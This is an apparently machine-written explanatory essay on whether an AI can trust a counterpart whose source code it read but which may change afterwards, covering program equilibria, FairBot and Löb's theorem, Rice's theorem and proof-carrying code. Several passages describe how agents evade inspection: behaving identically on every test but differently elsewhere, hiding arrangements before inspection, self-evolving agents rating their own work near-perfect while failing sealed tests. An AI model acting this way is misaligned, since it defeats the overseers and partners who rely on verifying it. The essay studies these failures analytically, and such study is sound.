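# Whether an AI can trust a counterpart whose source code it has read but whose later changes it cannot see

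## The question and a simple measure of trust

In game theory and AI safety research, mutual transparency is an arrangement in which computer programs read each other's source code, the instructions a program follows, before they interact. If an AI system is built on a neural network, the reader also needs its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A program could then examine the mechanism that will produce the other side's decision, rather than guess at its intentions as human negotiators must. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what may go wrong when many AI systems interact, lists mutual transparency among the ways to build trust between them but notes that it has not yet found practical applications.

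One difficulty is that an AI system reads another's code at one moment and has to act later, and software is easy to change without any outward sign. If the code showed that the other system would cooperate, or that it shared the reader's goals, how far can the reader still rely on that finding once the code may have changed unseen? A cruder version of this problem already exists. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools, often trust other agents and software components on first connecting to them and do little to check their behaviour afterwards.

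An AI system, the inspector, must decide whether to rely on a counterpart. It reads the counterpart's code, and a gap follows in which it cannot see the counterpart's workings. The inspector then acts, for instance by paying for something, and finally the counterpart acts, by delivering or failing to deliver. A change to the counterpart does as much damage after the payment as before it, so the risky period runs from the inspection to the counterpart's action. Inspecting the code again just before paying would shorten that period but not eliminate it.

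### What the inspector may doubt

An inspector that has read a counterpart's code and judged it cooperative can still be wrong in three ways. The counterpart may not be running the code it showed. The inspector may have misjudged what the code will do. Or the inspector may have read the right code and understood it correctly, but the counterpart may be running different code by the time it acts.

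Formal work usually assumes that the code shown is the code that runs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which studies agents that prove theorems about each other, every agent has a valid copy of its own source by definition. In practice, someone has to establish that the code matches, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that firms deploying agents might claim to run one kind of agent while running another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that a proof that some code is safe does not assure the recipient that the agent they are dealing with runs that code.

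Predicting what the code will do is a separate problem, and a hard one if the counterpart is a large neural network. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that advanced systems built by present methods could be about as opaque to each other as human brains are. It notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that we mostly don't understand even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. One reader objected that biologists cannot run the worm's brain because they have its wiring diagram but not the strengths of the connections, while an inspector with a network's weights can run the network. Another reader suggested running the counterpart in invented situations where it has an opportunity to betray. This seems a fair reply, although such tests only cover the situations that somebody thought to invent.

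A more careful inspection reduces both of these doubts. It cannot settle whether the code will still be running later, because that has not happened yet and there is nothing to read. The essay adds that an agent may have arranged something in its surroundings before it let itself be inspected. Even a perfect reading of the agent would miss this arrangement, because it is no longer part of the agent.

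### Where later changes come from

Some programs rewrite themselves. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes programming agents that modify their own tools, workflows and scaffolds (the ordinary code wrapped around a language model), and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also covers agents that retrain their own weights on data they generated. The original code contains the rule for making these changes, so an inspector who has read it could in principle work out what the program would become if they also knew every later input and the result of every random draw.

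The inspector does not know the later inputs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. An agent at step t has four parts: its weights, its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. It acts, gets feedback from its environment, generates possible updates and applies one or none, which produces the agent at step t + 1. An inspector at step 0 may hold all four parts and the update rule, but the environment at steps 1, 2 and 3 affects every later version. The program's own checks on its changes offer little reassurance. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* cites experiments in which the scores that agents gave their own work stayed near perfect while their performance in sealed tests remained low or got worse.

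An owner's change comes from outside the code, so the inspector cannot learn from the source that the firm running the counterpart will install a new version on Thursday or add a line to its prompt. To predict such a change, the inspector has to study what the owner wants, how often it releases new versions, and what it would lose by making the change.

The remaining source is learning from new data. Chen and colleagues note that by default a deployed language model's weights do not change as it is used. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that fixed weights ensure a counterpart will behave as it did on the day of inspection. In the study, seven language models built up a memory of harmless tasks they had completed. On each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant memories and added them to its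 prompt. The researchers compared how often the agents went along with harmful requests before and after building up this memory.

On a test for web-browsing agents, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it rose for every model on all three tests. Longer prompts did not cause the increase, because when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o scored 38% and Claude 17%. Complying with harmful requests differs from cooperating with another agent, so the size of the effect does not carry over. But the weights never changed, so an inspector that had read them and ignored the memory would have missed the change in behavior.

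### Commitment and the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave it worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe that the actor will follow through. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes hard commitment devices, which remove an option (an invading army burns its boats), from soft ones, which attach a penalty to it. Code that nobody can alter would be a hard device, while a fine for altering it would be a soft one.

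The standard example of why commitment is needed is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player gets T for defecting on a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this, the inspector's payoff first:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
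|---|---|---|
| Inspector cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Inspector defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The problem remains when the players move in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn is ripe tomorrow expects no return for helping today, so neither helps and both lose their harvest. The inspector is in the position of the farmer who has to help first.

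*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that the players in this game already know the payoffs, so better information about them would change nothing, but the players lack a way to bind themselves. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player can take the 5 and leave the promiser with 0. The players need a conditional commitment, to cooperate if and only if the other side does, and a program can embody one. A conditional cooperator is a program that cooperates only if it establishes that the other side will cooperate. Game theorists call a set of programs that read each other's code a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different program.

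All this holds only while the program stays in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a player who has seen another's intention should expect the other to act on it when the other would benefit from ignoring it, and suggests that transparent agents may do better with "action protocols" they cannot revoke. Inspecting a program reveals its protocol but doesn't make it irrevocable. If the counterpart can still change the program, the inspector has seen something closer to an intention.

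### How much doubt cooperation can bear

Suppose the inspection left no doubt that the counterpart was a conditional cooperator, and let q be the probability that it has become a plain defector by the time it acts. If the inspector cooperates, it gets R with probability 1 − q and S with probability q. If the inspector defects, it gets P either way, because an unchanged conditional cooperator answers defection with defection. Cooperating pays when

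(1 − q)R + qS > P, which is to say when q < (R − P)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 2/3. The inspector should therefore cooperate even if the counterpart is somewhat more likely than not to have become a defector, because compared with mutual defection, it gains two points if its trust is well placed and loses only one if it is not. If S is −10 instead, the limit drops to 2/13, or about 15%. The value of T does not affect the limit, since a conditional cooperator never gives the inspector a chance to earn it.

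The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), states the same rule as a bet. One should place trust if the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing exceeds the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Here the gain is R − P and the loss is P − S, so the odds that the counterpart is unchanged must be better than 1 to 2 in the mild game and better than 11 to 2 in the harsh one. Coleman's main example is a London banker who lent £200,000 to a Norwegian shipowner within minutes, on the basis of a telephone call. The banker knew what he could lose and had some idea of what he might gain, but he didn't know whether the shipowner would repay him. Coleman treats the search for information as an attempt to move the probability of repayment well away from the threshold at which the decision changes. Inspecting a counterpart's source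 code does the same for the probability that it is unchanged, but the effect fades as days pass.

How quickly later changes undo the assurance gained from reading the code depends on how often they happen. If the counterpart has a 1% chance of turning into a defector each day, then q, the probability that it has done so after t days, is 1 − 0.99^t. This reaches 2/13 after a little over 16 days and 2/3 after about 109. At a tenth of that daily rate, q takes roughly ten times as long to reach the same values. The 1% is an assumption, and the constant rate is a simplification. If the owner releases a new version every month, q stays level between releases and jumps at each one. The measure of trust depends only on the value of q when the counterpart acts.

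Two variations change the limit. The first is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player may decline to play and take a payoff between P and R. An inspector that can walk away with 2 points compares cooperation with 2 instead of 1, so it tolerates much less doubt. In the second, the counterpart shares the inspector's goals, and a better model is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, and neither gains by deserting the other. With the encyclopedia's payoffs, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a partner who has gone after hares is worth 0. Hunters who keep these preferences have no trouble cooperating if one moves before the other. An inspector that fears its partner's preferences have changed should hunt stag only if q is below 1/4.

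| Inspector's situation | Limit on q | Days to reach it at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 109.3 |
| The same, with S = −10 | 2/13 | 16.6 |
| Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, may decline for 2 | 1/3 | 40.3 |
| S = −10, may decline for 2 | 1/13 | 8.0 |
| Stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 0 | 1/4 | 28.6 |

These figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the inspector saw the true code and understood it. Suppose it is 95% sure that the code shown was the code running. If so, it is 95% sure that it read the code correctly, and if both are true, it is 95% sure that nothing has changed since. It is then about 86% sure of all three. If the counterpart is a defector whenever any of the three is false, q is about 14%, just under the limit for the game where the inspector loses 10 points if betrayed.

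The inspector could also give up some points to read the code again just before acting. Suppose this second reading would reveal any change, and none could follow. If the inspector would otherwise have cooperated, the reading is worth q(P − S), the expected loss it avoids. At q = 10% this is 0.1 points in the mild game and 1.1 in the harsh one, so it is easy to check too much when little is at stake. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), which measures trust between language models by how much of a limited budget each uses to verify its peers, found that the agent that never came to trust the others lost in every adverse scenario. Nearly all its deaths in the game came from a penalty for indecision that was part of the rules, so the result illustrates the harm of endless checking but doesn't show how large it would be elsewhere.

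The calculation treats change as random, like the wear on machine parts, but a counterpart or its owner may also choose to change because the inspector trusted it. Once the inspector has cooperated, switching to defection raises the counterpart's payoff from 3 to 5, so T is central to the counterpart's decision even though the inspector's calculation leaves it out. The probability q then depends on the size of that gain and on any losses from switching. Economists have studied this incentive in contracts that the parties can change in secret.

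## Proofs about programs whose code stays fixed

If nothing could change the counterpart after the inspection, the inspector would only have to work out what the code does. Logicians and computer scientists have studied this case since the 1980s. They have proved that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary players do better by defecting. These proofs show the most that inspection could achieve, because they assume the code never changes.

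The usual setting is the program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program takes the other programs' source code as input and returns an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes this game, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in it, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

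### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest conditional cooperator cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later writers call this program CliqueBot. Two copies of it get 3 points each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so the pair of copies is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved that comparing code can support many other outcomes too, a kind of result game theorists call a folk theorem. A set of average payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently, and if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that minimum is 1 point. One equilibrium therefore has one player always cooperating and the other defecting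 half the time, for averages of 1.5 and 4 points. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Reading code lets a player enforce an agreement, but that player may still get a low payoff from it.

CliqueBot is also brittle. If two programmers write it separately and one adds a blank line, the two versions defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance. This is a serious drawback for an inspector whose counterpart is regularly updated, because a harmless security fix would end cooperation just as a hostile change would.

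### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program designed to respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

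FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements about what programs do. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, but the other's action depends on a proof about the first. This looks like an endless regress, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with the code.

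A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write □φ for the statement "Peano Arithmetic contains a proof of φ". Löb's theorem says:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

Someone who trusts Peano Arithmetic will believe of any statement that if Peano Arithmetic proves it, it is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove this about a particular statement only if it can also prove the statement itself, so requiring such a proof is a stronger condition than it looks.

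To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The second FairBot searches for a proof of A and cooperates if there is one, so its code guarantees □A → B. The first program's code guarantees □B → A in the same way. Now suppose there is a proof of "A and B". It contains a proof of A and a proof of B, so both programs find what they are looking for, and A and B both come true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this short piece of reasoning, which means that it proves

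□(A and B) → (A and B).

This is the condition in Löb's theorem, so Peano Arithmetic also proves "A and B". Both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

The regress disappears because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself. Let C stand for "both programs cooperate", and construct a statement Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C". The argument has four steps:

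1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Peano Arithmetic can check that proof, so it also proves that Ψ has one. Combining this with what Ψ asserts gives a proof of C.
2. The code of the two programs guarantees that if C has a proof, then C is true.
3. It follows that if Ψ has a proof, then C is true. But that is exactly what Ψ asserts, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and C is true.

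This argument leads to cooperation because one line in FairBot's code makes it cooperate when its proof search succeeds. If FairBot instead defected when it found a proof of defection, the same reasoning would lead both programs to defect.

FairBot tolerates far more variation in its counterpart's code than CliqueBot does. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. An update that doesn't change the counterpart's behavior need not end cooperation if the inspector can still find the proof.

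FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, though it could have earned 5 points by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. This second proof may use an extra axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, so an inspector that simply trusts its counterpart will lose out against PrudentBot.

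### Proofs of limited length

FairBot may have to search forever, which no real program can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell limit the search in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Their program DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every possible proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that the opponent will cooperate.

The limit on proof length can decide the outcome. The same paper describes the reverse program, CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates, because no such proof fits in ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CUPOD defects.

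The paper uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate if k is large enough. It also reports that about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty had five minutes to discuss in small groups what the two copies would do, and around 95% of them predicted that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

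The theorem does not establish how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests that a good bound would show what resources are needed, beyond what is possible in principle. Search time is also a problem, since checking all strings in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* replies that the search order does not affect the result. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

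This helps only if somebody has a proof to try. DUPOC defects against a counterpart that would have cooperated if the counterpart's code is too complex to analyse within the limit. The paper presents this as an advantage because it rewards programs that are easy to verify. Large neural networks are not easy to verify, so an inspector that insisted on proof would probably refuse to cooperate with nearly all of them.

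An inspector that instead cooperated unless it found a proof that its counterpart would defect, as CUPOD does, could be exploited. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Their proof uses the fact that, in their formal system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two must play opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

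The same researchers found a mistake in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, in which three specialists had stated that DIMCID, a simple program they wrote themselves, cooperates with unconditional cooperators. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. If it finds such a proof, the statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is trivially true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists once the limit on proof length is large enough, so DIMCID defects against everyone.

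Duclaux and colleagues guard against such slips by checking their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve small programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved question in logic, which is roughly whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search of the same length will fail.

### Running the other program

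An inspector can also run the counterpart's code to see what it does. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither will ever finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it simply cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each also has a probability ε of ending the chain. With ε at 5%, the chain averages 20 runs.

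An unconditional defector can exploit this program slightly, getting 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2. It could have had 3 points by cooperating, so a cooperator has no reason to switch to defection. Cooper and colleagues favor simulation because it works on programs that nobody can interpret, including large neural networks, and because it treats two programs the same if they behave the same.

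With three or more players, the method can fail because if each program simulates two others, the simulations multiply faster than they stop, at least when ε is small. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number that determines how many layers of simulation it may start, and by giving the simulated programs smaller numbers. If all the programs also share a random sequence, simulation can support practically every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Without shared randomness it cannot, because a player may defect only occasionally, at random, and a simulation will miss some of these defections.

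One of their examples is close to the inspector's position. A player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. Money sent doubles to $6. The second player can then be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2, or greedy, keeping everything. Suppose the sender runs the second player's program once and sends the money if that run is fair. A program that is greedy with probability q then earns

(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

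on average. This is highest at q = 1/4, where it comes to $2.25, so it pays to be greedy a quarter of the time. In the solution that Cooper and colleagues give, the sender runs the program twice, with independent random inputs, and sends the money only if both runs are fair. The second player then earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0, and being fair every time is the best policy.

The second run removes the gain from random cheating with little overhead. It works because the sender tests the same program that later decides what to return, with only the random inputs changed. If the second player could install another program after the money arrived, even many test runs would not protect the sender.

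### Acting on a belief instead of the code

An inspector often has less information than the full source code. It may be able to question the counterpart, or it may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues call this partial transparency. Their model has a finite set of possible programs, which both players know. When a player submits a program π, the opponent's program receives a belief τ(π), which assigns a probability to each program in the set. The function τ, called a transparency map, describes how much one side can learn about the other.

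The model reduces to more familiar games in two limiting cases. If τ(π) always gives probability 1 to the true program, the opponent knows which program it faces, and the game is Tennenholtz's program game. If τ(π) is the same for every program, the opponent learns nothing about the program, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

The researchers ran computer experiments on the cases in between, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The eight programs were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate their opponents. At each setting, they worked out all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs met at random and those that earned more than average became more common.

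With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Cooperation can be stable even if some programs don't check their opponents. In one equilibrium, two-thirds of the programs cooperate unconditionally and one-third are DUPOC. A defector in that population gets 3 points against an unconditional cooperator and 0 against DUPOC, so it averages 2, no more than the cooperators get. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9.

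To model partial transparency, the researchers built beliefs that gave more weight to programs resembling the true one. They measured resemblance in one version by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and in another by comparing the structure of the programs' code. The transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so t = 0.5 means that the signal removes 1.5 bits on average.

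Each program cooperated if its belief gave a probability of at least α, the caution level, to opponents that it would cooperate with. At an α of 0.9, a program therefore cooperates with up to 10% doubt, and 1 − α corresponds to the limit on q in the inspector's calculation. The researchers tried 101 levels of transparency, and the table gives the lowest at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

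| Caution level α | Beliefs based on behavior | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and beliefs based on behavior, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, while at t = 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency.

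The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they depend on how the nine unsettled pairings turn out, two of which occur among these eight programs. The researchers assumed that proofs of a failed search do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but each caution level no longer had a single threshold. The rule for acting on beliefs is also crude. In both versions, the true program always received the highest probability, so a program that considered only the most likely candidate would have identified its opponent at any transparency above zero. The experiments measure how much information a cautious averaging rule needs, which is more than a cleverer rule would need.

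### Two counterparts that look the same

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that applies to any rule. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it could replace any program it might submit with one that takes whatever action the player likes and leaves the opponent with the same belief. In their example, the opponent tests a program from outside, and its owner could replace it with one that behaves identically on every test and differently everywhere else. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only equilibrium outcomes in which neither player randomizes over programs are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

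Their model has no passage of time, and each program stays as its player submitted it. Their paper does not cover later modification, but the result can be applied to it with a small change of definition, in which a "program" means the code on the day of the inspection together with whatever will replace it before the counterpart acts. An inspector that has read every line of the code that day then has full transparency about one part of the program and perhaps none about the rest.

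Consider two counterparts whose code is the same on the day of the inspection. One will remain a conditional cooperator. The owner of the other will turn it into a defector next week, and nothing that the inspector can see reveals this. Both produce the same belief μ:

τ(lasting cooperator) = τ(counterpart that will change) = μ.

Any rule that the inspector could follow takes μ as its input, so it must give the same answer for both.

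| The inspector's response to μ | Lasting cooperator gets | Counterpart that will change gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | T = 5 |
| Defect | P = 1 | P = 1 |

A counterpart whose code will change never does worse than one whose code stays fixed, and sometimes does better. A better proof would not help FairBot, because its proof is still true of the code it read, but different code now chooses the action. The guarantee that FairBot never cooperates with a defector therefore holds only if the code each program reads is the code that will act, which the program game assumes.

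Cooperation breaks down even if only the counterpart can change unseen. Suppose it can always switch to defection without affecting the inspector's belief. Then in any equilibrium without randomized programs, the counterpart defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the inspector does. The inspector defects too, because always defecting guarantees it at least 1 point, while cooperating with a defector would give it 0. The outcome is the same as if neither had read any code.

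This conclusion is less favorable to cooperation than the inspector's earlier calculation, in which cooperating could be worthwhile despite a fair amount of doubt. The earlier calculation treated changes as random, but owners who change their programs because they benefit will keep doing so until inspectors stop cooperating.

This argument can fail in two ways. The owner could lose more by making the change than the 2 points (T − R) it would gain. Or the inspector could have evidence that differs between the two counterparts, so that it no longer holds the same belief about both. Some of this evidence might be in the code itself. If the counterpart rewrites itself, the inspector could try to prove that every version it can produce will also cooperate. Whether such a proof is possible depends on the limits of formal logic.

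## Logical limits on predicting how a program will change

No method can determine, for every possible self-modifying counterpart, whether it will go on cooperating. This is true even if the inspector has a complete and accurate copy of the counterpart's code, understands every line, and knows every input the counterpart will ever receive. For many particular counterparts, however, the inspector can find a proof.

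### A counterpart that waits for another program to finish

The impossibility comes from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's code and uses H to check whether that program would finish when run on its own code. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. H is therefore wrong about what D does when run on its own code.

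Now take any program M and build a counterpart around it. In each round, the counterpart does the following:

1. It runs M for one more step.
2. If M has not finished, it cooperates.
3. If M has finished, it replaces its goal with that of an unconditional defector and defects from then on.

Suppose a counterpart runs one step of a program M each round and becomes a defector if M halts. It keeps its original goal forever exactly when M never halts. A general method for deciding whether counterparts keep their goals could therefore be used to decide whether any given program halts. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the general method cannot exist.

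In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader result, now known as Rice's theorem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which resembles the argument above. The proof takes a program q that has the property and builds a new program that first runs M and then, if M finishes, behaves like q. If a program that never answers lacks the property, the new program has it exactly when M halts. If a program that never answers has the property, the same proof works with a q that lacks it.

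The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text. An inspector can always check whether the code matches an approved copy, as CliqueBot does, or whether it contains any instruction that writes to the program's own file. But banning such instructions would not solve the problem, because the counterpart built around M could contain the defector's code from the start and switch to it when M finishes.

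An inspector can confirm that a counterpart will change by running a copy until it does. If the counterpart will never change, running the copy only shows that it has not changed yet, so the inspector needs a proof. Sometimes the inspector's proof system doesn't contain one. For example, a counterpart might search through all proofs in Peano Arithmetic and stop cooperating only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Almost all mathematicians believe that no such proof exists, in which case the counterpart will cooperate forever. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an inspector that reasons in Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that this counterpart will keep cooperating. The inspector could switch to a stronger system, but someone could then build a counterpart that searches for contradictions in that one.

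### What the inspector can still prove

Rice's theorem applies to methods that must give the right answer for every program. An inspector deals with one counterpart at a time, and it can decline to cooperate if it finds no proof. It also doesn't need to know what the counterpart will do forever. If the counterpart will act after a million steps and its inputs are known, the inspector can always get an answer by running a copy for a million steps, though this may be slow.

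Predicting the counterpart's behavior by running its code is impractical when its inputs are unknown. If it receives 20 yes-or-no messages between the inspection and the delivery, the inspector has about a million possible histories to run. With 100 messages, there are about 10³⁰. A proof can cover all of them at once, and for some programs such a proof is easy. The inspector sorts every situation the counterpart could be in into a few groups, such as "trading", "updating prices", "waiting for the owner" and "goal replaced". It then links each group to those that can follow it, adding a link wherever it is unsure. If no chain of links leads from "trading" to "goal replaced", no sequence of inputs can take the counterpart from one to the other, however long it runs. An unnecessary link may cause a false alarm but cannot hide a real route.

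In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. But they argue that a finite set of operations proved to be aligned can generate infinitely many systems with the same guarantee. They therefore want the guarantee to come from a model's architecture instead of from checks on the finished model. They also want to require every model to reach a final state in finite time.

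A program that halts can still betray the inspector first, so the inspector must rely mainly on the proven operations. These help only with properties that still hold when modules are combined. For example, two modules that each stay within a $60 spending limit can together overspend a shared budget of $100.

The counterpart can supply the proof for the inspector to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, advocate proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is quick, even if finding it required an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python proof checker that can handle proofs in the standard axioms of mathematics. This approach moves most of the work to the counterpart, which has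 a reason to do it if it wants the inspector's trust. Some programs that are too complex for DUPOC to analyse could win its cooperation by supplying a short enough proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose formal rules for changing a system, such as a fixed voting procedure for updates. An inspector worried about later changes would want a rule that every new version must come with a proof that it meets the same specification, including this rule. The counterpart would then have to prove that its successors are trustworthy.

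### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The program's axioms describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, a formula that scores how well its future goes. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Because the unchanged program could find a better rewrite later, the proof must also show that waiting is not worth it.

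Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine cannot change its own code unless it proves the change is an improvement, and that in some environments it would never find such a proof.

An inspector that read a Gödel machine's code would know what standard the next rewrite had to meet, but this wouldn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose the utility function counts only points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the axioms imply that the inspector will cooperate first and cannot retaliate. The machine could then prove that defecting would raise its score from 3 to 5, and would rewrite itself to defect. The proof requirement protects the inspector only if the utility function gives weight to keeping the agreement and the axioms describe the world correctly.

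A further difficulty arises when the successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action will achieve its goal G. It considers handing over to a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it might reason as follows:

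1. The successor will take some action b.
2. It takes an action only if S proves that the action achieves G.
3. S therefore proves that b achieves G.
4. Therefore b achieves G.

The agent cannot justify step 4. It needs

□(b achieves G) → (b achieves G)

for every action b that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for a particular b only if it can prove outright that b achieves G. The agent would have to check every possible action in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can work things out for itself.

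The same theorem helped the two FairBots, because finding a proof made them cooperate. But a proof that an action will achieve a goal doesn't cause the action to achieve it, so the agent has to rely on S being sound, meaning that S proves only true statements.

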